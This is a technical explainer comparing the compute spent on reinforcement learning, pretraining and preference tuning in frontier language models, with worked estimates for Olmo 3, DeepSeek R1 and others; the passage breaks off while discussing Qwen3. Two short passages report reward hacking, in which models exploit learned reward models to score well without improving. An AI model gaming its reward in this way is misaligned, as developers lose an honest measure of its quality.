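# How much frontier AI training compute goes to reinforcement learning, compared with pretraining and preference tuning

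## Training stages and how their compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, and turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Until 2024, pretraining took nearly all of the training compute, meaning the arithmetic done on specialised chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and is adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers have put growing amounts of compute into it since.

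The size of those amounts relative to pretraining depends partly on the unit. For one well-documented open model, reinforcement learning used roughly 0.4% as much compute as pretraining when measured in arithmetic operations and 9% when measured in chip time.

### What the model learns from at each stage

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in web pages, books, code and other text, and training adjusts its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to make the actual next token more likely. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. Many developers add a shorter "mid-training" phase on hand-picked data and another phase on very long documents. Both phases still use next-token prediction and are small compared with the main run. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but has had little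 training in answering questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers that people or other models wrote. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a much smaller dataset. For reasoning models, the examples are often long worked solutions from an existing reasoning model.

Preference tuning starts with comparisons in which a person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. This takes little compute because the language model generates nothing during training.

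In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model gets a task, usually in mathematics or programming, and makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. An automatic check then scores each attempt by whether the final answer matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, so RLVR needs neither example answers to copy nor human judgements. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Because each update changes the model, RLVR must use compute to generate new attempts for every round, whereas SFT can reuse the same fixed data.

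When a task has no automatic check, a developer can have another language model grade the attempt against written criteria, which gives a rubric reward. RLHF, RLVR and rubric rewards use much the same loop and differ in where the score comes from. So if a developer reports using more compute for "reinforcement learning", readers can infer something about the balance with pretraining, but not how that compute was split between verifiable rewards and human preference.

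In on-policy distillation, a student model makes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but it learns from a teacher model instead of a pass-or-fail grade. The teacher, which stays fixed, computes its own probabilities for every token in each attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* that the method has been used in several recent large models to merge specialist teachers into one student.

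### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. The standard estimate for training is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes out of the matrix multiplications that make up most of the network's work, and JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of Google's JAX software, derives it. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass with two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One works out how the error depends on each parameter, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. That adds 4. Generating text requires the forward pass alone, so it costs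 about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the cost of training on that token.

For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts training FLOP this way. The rule also ignores attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. In Beam's pretraining, it accounted for about 2% of the total, which is small enough to ignore. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives a fuller formula with a term proportional to sequence length. That term can be a larger share of the total in reinforcement learning on attempts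 of tens of thousands of tokens, so the simple rule tends to undercount RL compute by more than it undercounts pretraining on short texts.

When nobody has published token counts, researchers can still estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilization, the fraction of that peak the workload achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50% on its methods page, *Estimation*. The group prefers to count operations where it can, because utilization is usually a guess.

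### Inside one reinforcement learning step

Most open work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, say eight, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Some versions also divide the scores by the spread of the rewards. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, though generating it took as much compute as any other group.

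Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the compute of such training into three parts:

F_total = F_rollout + F_update + F_reward

F_rollout is the compute used to generate the attempts, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. F_update is the compute used to train on those attempts, about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on every generated token therefore takes at least 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

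Common recipes add to this. Many compare the model at each step with a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, to keep it from drifting too far, and that copy must also process every attempt. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts 10 FLOP with a reference model and 8 without. Liu and colleagues also count 10, because they use no reference model but recompute the probability of each generated token before the update, which adds 2. A recipe that does both uses 12, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. For on-policy distillation, Liu and colleagues count the same 10 per student parameter, plus 2 per teacher parameter for running the teacher on the student's output.

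F_reward ranges from almost nothing to a large share of total compute. Comparing a final answer with a stored one takes very little. In the first reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train reasoning models in Cantonese, reward computation took 0.003 hours (about 11 seconds) over 150 steps. A grader that is itself a language model takes more, because it has to process the whole attempt. Wilhelm and Kao had a 7-billion-parameter model score the reasoning steps of a 3-billion-parameter one. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the grader used about 14 billion FLOP to read each token, while the smaller model used 6 billion to write it. The update's share of total compute fell from about 72% with rule-based rewards to about 44% in the best runs with the learned grader. Wilhelm and Kao caution that this doesn't mean such graders need less learning. The share fell because the grader's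 own compute is part of the total.

All of these factors apply only if the model trains on everything it generates, and often it doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a training run for an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts over many turns and reads the results of its actions. The run dropped every group of attempts that all earned the same reward. Generation, including repeated reading of the growing record, took 89% of the FLOP, and updates took 11%. At 2 FLOP per token for generation and 6 for training, those shares imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on. A token count for reinforcement learning is therefore of limited use unless one knows which tokens it covers. In this run, multiplying the training tokens by 6 would capture only a ninth of the compute, while multiplying the generation tokens by 6 would overstate the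 total by a factor of 2.7.

### Two estimates worked through

An Epoch AI newsletter on reasoning models contains two small calculations, one by each method.

Phi-4-reasoning is a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph in Microsoft's report, and so got

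90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which it put at less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) supports the step count and the batch size: it mentions about 6,000 examples with 8 attempts each, and 90 × 64 is 5,760. (Strictly, the model with the reinforcement learning is Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Plain Phi-4-reasoning stops after SFT.)

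The weak point of this estimate is the factor of 6, which covers the update but not the generation of the 460 million tokens, another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Microsoft's recipe also penalizes drift from a reference model, which has to process every token too and adds a further 2. With a factor of 10, the total is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, two-thirds higher. The correction makes little difference for a run this small. It would matter a good deal for a model whose reinforcement learning compute approached its pretraining compute, because multiplying by 6 would understate the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute by a quarter to a half.

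Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, calls for the hardware method, since Nvidia published chip time: 140,000 hours on its H100 processors for the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Nvidia derived the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning is roughly 0.4% of that. It is fairly safe to conclude that the share was under 1%. Nvidia generated the attempts in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, but even doubling the whole estimate gives less than 0.8%. The 1.5 × 10²³ figure is much less certain because it assumes 30% utilization, which Epoch AI took from ordinary large-scale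 training, and Epoch said that reinforcement learning might differ. At 5% utilization, the same chip time would amount to only 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Neither number measures the compute needed to train a model to reason from scratch. Both models first went through SFT on worked solutions from other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's model and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's. DeepSeek and OpenAI had therefore already done part of the reinforcement learning behind the two models' abilities.

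### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars disagree

A GPU-hour is one hour of time on one graphics processor, whether or not it is busy. Ratios between training stages would be the same in GPU-hours and in FLOP if every stage kept the chips equally busy, but several factors combine to keep them much less busy in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

A model generates tokens one after another, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Memory traffic therefore usually limits the speed of generation, whereas arithmetic limits training, because the chip processes thousands of tokens in parallel for each fetch. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case of generating 64 texts at once on an Nvidia H20. The job required about 11 operations for each byte fetched, but the chip needs 74 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Because of this workload,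 and not a software fault, the chip reached 12% of its peak arithmetic speed with memory running at 80% of its limit.

Generating more texts at once increases throughput. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an idealised calculation in which generating 32 times as many texts in parallel made each generation step only 2.32 times slower. But every text in progress takes up memory, and long reasoning fills it quickly.

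Waiting also adds to the time, because attempts vary greatly in length and, in the simplest set-up, the update can't begin until the last one is finished. In the Cantonese project's larger model, attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. Generation made up 81% to 87% of a typical step in the project's later stage. Elsewhere, Gholipour and colleagues found that generation's share was 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning, and they cite earlier studies with figures from 70% to over 90%. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports 50–76%. Overlapping generation and updating shortens the wait, but the updates then use attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model.

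Training agents involves more waiting, because a model learning to use a browser or a code repository has to stop while the web page loads or the tests run. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) describe computer-use tasks that last several hours and note that most training environments run on separate servers with ordinary processors. The AI chips may be idle while those servers work. In the *ROSE* (2026) experiments, on agents with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the rollout stage took over 70% of training time, and many chips were idle until a few slow attempts finished.

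Olmo 3 shows what this adds up to, because its developers published the accounts stage by stage. According to Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1,050,287 GPU-hours. RLVR for its reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, took 95,900, of which 68,500 went to the processors that generated attempts and 27,400 to those that updated the model. That is 9.1% of pretraining. (Adding mid-training and long-document training to the pretraining side lowers it to 8.7%.)

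The ratio in FLOP has to be estimated from token counts. The updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens. If the model generated that many tokens and trained on all of them, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, RLVR used about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining. The generators probably also produced attempts that the updates never used, which would make the true figure somewhat higher. Even with ten tokens generated for each one used in training, it would be only about 1.4%.

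Most of the gap comes from idle or half-used hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the processors that ran updates spent 75% of their time waiting for data, even though the team had assigned 20 machines to generation and 8 to updates. An idle chip draws less power, so the energy ratio falls between the other two.

| Compared with pretraining | FLOP | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think, RLVR only | about 0.4% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
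| EngGPT2, all post-training | 0.65% | 1.7% | not published |

The other model in the table, from the Italian company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports 235,000 GPU-hours and 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining, against 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for post-training. Utilization averaged 21% in pretraining and stayed well below 10% in post-training. Because this post-training was mostly fine-tuning and alignment, one would expect the smaller gap between the model's GPU-hour and FLOP ratios. The gap also varies with the training setup. *Thomson* (2026) reports utilization of 85% for continued pretraining and 35% to 56% for reinforcement learning, a difference of well under threefold.

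Cost is proportional to GPU-hours when every hour has the same price. Engineering Group assumed €2 per hour throughout, so its post-training cost 1.7% as much as its pretraining, the same ratio as in GPU-hours. At the $2 per hour that Epoch AI treats as a typical cloud price, the RLVR of Olmo 3 Think cost about $190,000 and the pretraining $2.1 million. In a large company, the price per hour can differ between stages. Generation can run on chips with less arithmetic power but fast memory, or at night on machines that serve customers by day. Patel and AJ say at least one laboratory generates synthetic training data on such spare capacity, effectively for free. The servers that run agents' environments also cost money, but GPU-hour counts exclude them.

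GPU-hours or dollars are the better measure of what developers give up to do reinforcement learning, since a chip sitting idle during a run is unavailable for other work. FLOP is the better unit for comparing models across hardware generations, and most outside estimates use it. Ratios in FLOP and ratios in GPU-hours do not belong on the same trend line.

### Ratio and share

Reinforcement learning compute can be reported as a ratio or a share. The RL-to-pretraining ratio divides it by the compute spent on pretraining the same model, while the RL share divides it by a total that includes reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 50 on reinforcement learning, the ratio is 50% and the share of the two stages combined is 33%. The two measures are nearly equal when reinforcement learning is small relative to pretraining, and the difference grows as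 reinforcement learning does. "Half" could therefore mean that reinforcement learning used half as much compute as pretraining, which is a ratio of 50%, or that the two stages used equal amounts, which is a share of 50% and a ratio of 100%.

RL's share of compute also depends on the total it is measured against. The 95,900 GPU-hours of RLVR for Olmo 3 Think are 7.9% of the GPU-hours used from the start of pretraining to the finished model. They are 84% of its post-training GPU-hours, or 99% excluding an SFT stage it shares with its non-reasoning counterpart. These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They exclude experiments and failed attempts, which took 82% of the GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family as a whole.

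The total can also mislead when a developer starts from someone else's base model. In the Cantonese project, RLVR took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, SFT and preference tuning took 327 combined. Reinforcement learning therefore made up 84% of the GPU-hours the project used on these stages, but that figure excludes the base model's original pretraining.

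## From preference tuning to the first reasoning models, 2022 to early 2025

### The balance before reasoning models

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, was its GPT-3 language model with SFT and RLHF added so that it would follow instructions. OpenAI published compute figures for pretraining and for both later stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The RL-to-pretraining ratio was therefore

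60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

and SFT added another 0.1%. This is a ratio in FLOP. OpenAI gave no GPU-hours, but that ratio was probably higher, since reinforcement learning tends to leave chips idle for more of the time.

The 1.6% figure somewhat overstates the compute used to learn from preferences, because the 60 petaflop/s-days also include next-token training on pretraining data. OpenAI mixed this training into the reinforcement learning because RLHF on its own made the model worse at several standard language tasks.

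This small amount of training had a large effect. Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had made its models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. It also thought that spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for its customers' tasks.

But developers can't keep improving a model just by running preference-based reinforcement learning for longer. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough training the language model finds answers that score well without being good. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that the reward from its helpfulness model kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming.

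Epoch AI estimates that pretraining in this period usually took about 100 times more compute than post-training. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT give a ratio of 56 to 1. Measured in GPU-hours, the gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to long documents and 5,000 for post-training, which is 0.2% of pretraining. The 5,000 hours cover only V3's own training, not the training of the early R1-series reasoning model whose output DeepSeek used to train V3.

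The name RLVR also comes from late 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) described a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The team applied SFT, then DPO, then a short stage of reinforcement learning in which an answer earned 10 points if it passed an automatic check and nothing if it failed. The roughly 30,000 tasks were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

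For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the final reinforcement learning run took 46 hours on 256 H100 processors, or about 11,800 GPU-hours. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The reinforcement learning run therefore used about 0.04% as many GPU-hours. It lasted only 75 steps, covered about 139,000 attempts, and raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 59.9% to 67.3%. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, before the score had levelled off. At 70 billion parameters, the gain did not show in the average over all benchmarks, which was 76.2 both before and after reinforcement learning.

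Within post-training, RLVR was already a large item. The table gives GPU-hours for the final runs of the two smaller models. (The reinforcement learning hours are slightly generous, because the team released a checkpoint from before the end of each run.)

| Tülu 3 model | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 192 | 520 |
| 70 billion parameters | 3,200 | 2,880 |

Preference tuning took much less compute. In a test during development, Lambert and colleagues ran DPO in about 4 hours on one eight-processor machine. RLHF on the same prompts took about 28 hours on two such machines, 14 times as much chip time, and scored slightly lower. The team therefore used DPO for preferences and kept reinforcement learning mainly for tasks with verifiable answers. The DPO time excludes generating and judging the answer pairs, so the true gap between the methods was smaller.

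### The first signs of growth

When OpenAI released o1, it published a chart of accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, against training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Epoch AI points out that pretraining has long shown the same kind of pattern. The chart gave developers a reason to think that more reinforcement learning would keep improving results, at least in mathematics.

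A second chart, from OpenAI's livestream announcing o3, plotted o1 and o3 on one curve. It showed the final version of o3 at ten times the training compute of o1, which OpenAI had released only about four months earlier. The presenters didn't explain what the horizontal axis measured. If it was all training compute, o3's entire training run used ten times as much as o1's, but if it was only reinforcement learning compute, the increase could have been small compared with the compute used for pretraining.

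Epoch AI thinks the axis shows only reinforcement learning compute, for two reasons. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart is plotted at about 10,000 times less compute than o3, yet it scored around 25% on AIME. A model trained with so little total compute would almost certainly have failed such a hard exam. Second, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from models that had barely begun pretraining, which would be strange. Arithmetic also supports this reading. All the checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run share the same pretraining, so their total compute can differ by a factor of 10,000 only if reinforcement learning used far more compute than pretraining.

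Epoch AI's reading is very likely right, but it establishes only how fast reinforcement learning compute grew from o1 to o3, not its ratio to pretraining compute, because the charts have no absolute units. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, for example, a tenfold increase could have taken reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of that amount, or from 10% to 100%. Epoch adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts training compute for reasoning models.

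Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a rough idea of the absolute amounts in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players", and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

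Amodei knew Anthropic's spending but could presumably only guess at that of OpenAI and DeepSeek, and it isn't clear whether his two small figures describe real models or just illustrate the point. He clearly believed that no company had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage. Epoch AI converts that threshold into about 10²⁶ FLOP, using the price of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The same money would buy fewer operations in reinforcement learning, where utilization is lower, so his statement is better evidence about dollars than about FLOP. It is also evidence that by early 2025 the head of a leading laboratory expected spending on reinforcement learning to grow at least a hundredfold.

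### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with benchmark scores close to o1's. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described the training, first in a paper released with the model and then more fully in a revised version. Both R1 and an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

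DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT first. The tasks came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. Simple rules rewarded the model for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken substantial compute.

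R1-Zero trained on 512 attempts per step, 16 at each of 32 questions. To save time, DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 attempts at once, then used them over the next 16 steps. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 tokens after that. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million attempts, 38 times as many as the largest Tülu 3 model had made. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

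R1-Zero's compute is a better measure of what it takes to teach reasoning than Phi-4-reasoning's or Llama-Nemotron Ultra's, because those two models first learned from the worked solutions of other reasoning models. The measure is still imperfect, since the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this but says that DeepSeek didn't include them on purpose.

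R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed languages in its reasoning, often Chinese and English, and wrote poorly outside the subjects it was trained on. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages.

The first was a small round of SFT, which DeepSeek called a "cold start". R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. The resulting model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was only 59.0%.

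DeepSeek then ran reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, again with 512 attempts per step. It added a reward for the share of words in the language of the question. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The AIME score recovered to 74.0% after this stage.

In the third stage, DeepSeek had a model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, a method called rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so two or three passes over them came to between 9 and 13 billion tokens. Pretraining had used 14.8 trillion tokens, so this fine-tuning required less than 0.1% as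 much compute.

The final stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 steps. This stage made little difference to mathematics scores but a large difference to scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges which answer is better.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 24.7% |
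| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT on V3-Base | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on V3-Base with 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Both rounds of SFT started again from V3-Base, so R1-Zero and Dev2 contributed only their written solutions to R1, not their learned parameters. Only the last 1,700 steps of all this reinforcement learning directly adjusted the released model's parameters. Before those steps began, Dev3 had nearly reached R1's final AIME score just by training on text from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

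DeepSeek also said that it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because solutions took so long to check that training became too slow. R1 was not much better than V3 at these tasks.

### What R1 cost

The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave no training cost. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported, and this expanded text lists the GPU-hours and cost. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, for a total of 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating the SFT data took another 5,000 GPU-hours and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the combined 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000.

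DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on the same type of chip and published those hours too, so the ratio needs no assumptions about utilization:

147,000 / 2,664,000 ≈ 5.5%

Without the data creation, the total is 142,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3% of pretraining GPU-hours. This is an upper limit for reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek didn't divide the 41,000 hours for R1 between SFT and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero alone comes to 3.8%.

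Whether the total should include R1-Zero depends on how training is defined. R1's training path depended on R1-Zero's solutions, which is a reason to include it. Counting only the final training run that led directly to the released parameters would exclude R1-Zero and give at most 1.5%. Either way, the figure leaves out experiments. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 processors, and published no hours for that work. Its V3 figures also leave out earlier research.

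Even so, DeepSeek used 29 times as many GPU-hours to make R1 as it had used for V3's post-training, with the same base model and type of chip. This was equal to 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining, up from 0.2% for V3. R1-Zero cost $202,000, which is between the two amounts Amodei had mentioned.

### Where the outside estimate went wrong

Between January and September, the best public figure for R1 was an outside estimate that Ege Erdil made soon after the release, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The later disclosure allows a rare check of such an estimate against the developer's own accounts.

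Erdil counted operations for the R1-Zero run. Figures in the January paper showed about 8,000 steps and an average length of about 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the number of attempts per step, so Erdil borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question from DeepSeek's earlier work:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

His factor of 8 was the sum of 4 FLOP per parameter for generation and 4 for the backward pass. He allowed twice the usual amount for generation because V3's attention mechanism needs unusually many operations. Erdil put pretraining at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which made reinforcement learning just under 20% of pretraining compute. He then assumed that reinforcement learning achieved the same utilization as V3's pretraining, about 23%, and estimated that it cost about $1 million.

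A second large round of reinforcement learning for R1 might have doubled that figure. Erdil still settled on $1 million for everything after V3, because he thought the estimated number of attempts might be too high. He called that estimate the biggest source of uncertainty and suggested that the true number could be half as large.

The final figure was 3.4 times too high: $1 million against $294,000. For R1-Zero alone, the comparison looks like this:

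| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Attempts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Attempts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| GPU-hours compared with pretraining | about 19% | 3.8% |

Erdil assumed 128 times too many attempts per step but slightly too few steps, so his total was about 98 times too high. Much of this error may come from a different reading of "batch size". In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek counts batch size in attempts, not questions. If the 1,024 in its earlier work was also a number of attempts, Erdil should not have multiplied it by 64. Without that factor, his total would have been 8.2 million attempts, about one and a half times the true number.

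Erdil's estimate of the number of attempts was off by a factor of 98, but the resulting estimate of GPU-hours was off by a factor of only about 5, because the assumed utilization was far too high and this offset much of the first error. With the disclosed number of attempts and Erdil's average length, his formula gives about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That work would have taken about 5,100 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining utilization. It actually took 101,000, or 20 times as many, which implies a utilization of just over 1%.

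The average response length is the uncertain part of this correction. DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, and responses then became much longer, so 4,000 tokens is probably too low for the full run. An average of 10,000 tokens would imply 1.6 × 10²² FLOP and about 3% utilization. With either average, utilization is below the 5% that Erdil considered and rejected as unrealistically low.

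DeepSeek's set-up makes such low utilization plausible. Each round produced 8,192 attempts on 512 processors, an average of 16 per processor, so each processor had few attempts to work on in parallel. The 10,400 steps took 650 rounds over 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, an attempt that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens would have taken 11 minutes, and most of the others would have finished much earlier.

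Erdil had checked his $1 million estimate against DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost $2.2 million at the company's standard rate for V3 and about $600,000 at its discounted rate, which seemed to support the estimate. But he used the same token count in both calculations, so the check could not reveal the error in the number of attempts. With 21 billion tokens, the standard rate gives about $23,000, far below the actual cost.

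The correction to Erdil's figure of nearly 20% is much larger in FLOP than in GPU-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used roughly 0.2% to 0.5% as much compute as pretraining in FLOP, and 3.8% as much in GPU-hours. The gap between the two measures is similar for Olmo 3 Think.

Epoch AI's later newsletter on reasoning models used Erdil's estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP or 20% of pretraining, as a possible baseline for o1 because the two models had similar scores. It also named two models whose reasoning training had exceeded 10²³ FLOP, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. With R1-Zero's disclosed settings, however, Erdil's formula gives only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, even if every attempt ran to its length limit.

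The disclosure removes the main reason for placing o1's reinforcement learning compute near a fifth of pretraining. o1 may still have used more compute than R1. Epoch AI had already warned that o1 was probably the larger model, judging by its price, and that the two companies' methods might differ in efficiency. If o1 started from a lower level, OpenAI could repeat the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 more times before reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, which affects Epoch's forecast of when that would happen.

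## What open-weight developers disclosed in 2025

Few developers followed DeepSeek in publishing GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. In 2025, several released reasoning models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, along with long technical reports that mostly cover methods and test scores. Outsiders have to estimate the size of a reinforcement learning run from a rental bill, a step count or a single percentage, and for some models none of these is available.

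### Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (2025) in January, the same month as R1. Moonshot argues that pretraining is limited by the amount of text that exists, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes its own training data by exploring and collecting rewards. The report describes training techniques, data recipes and infrastructure, but not in a way that lets readers derive the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute.

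Moonshot reused some of these methods in its next model, and *Kimi K2* (2025) explains how they save chip time. The same chips alternate between generating attempts and training on them, so neither job needs its own machines. When an attempt runs very long, the system pauses it and resumes it in the next round so the other chips don't sit idle.

Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed more in May. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Qwen pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives

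6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

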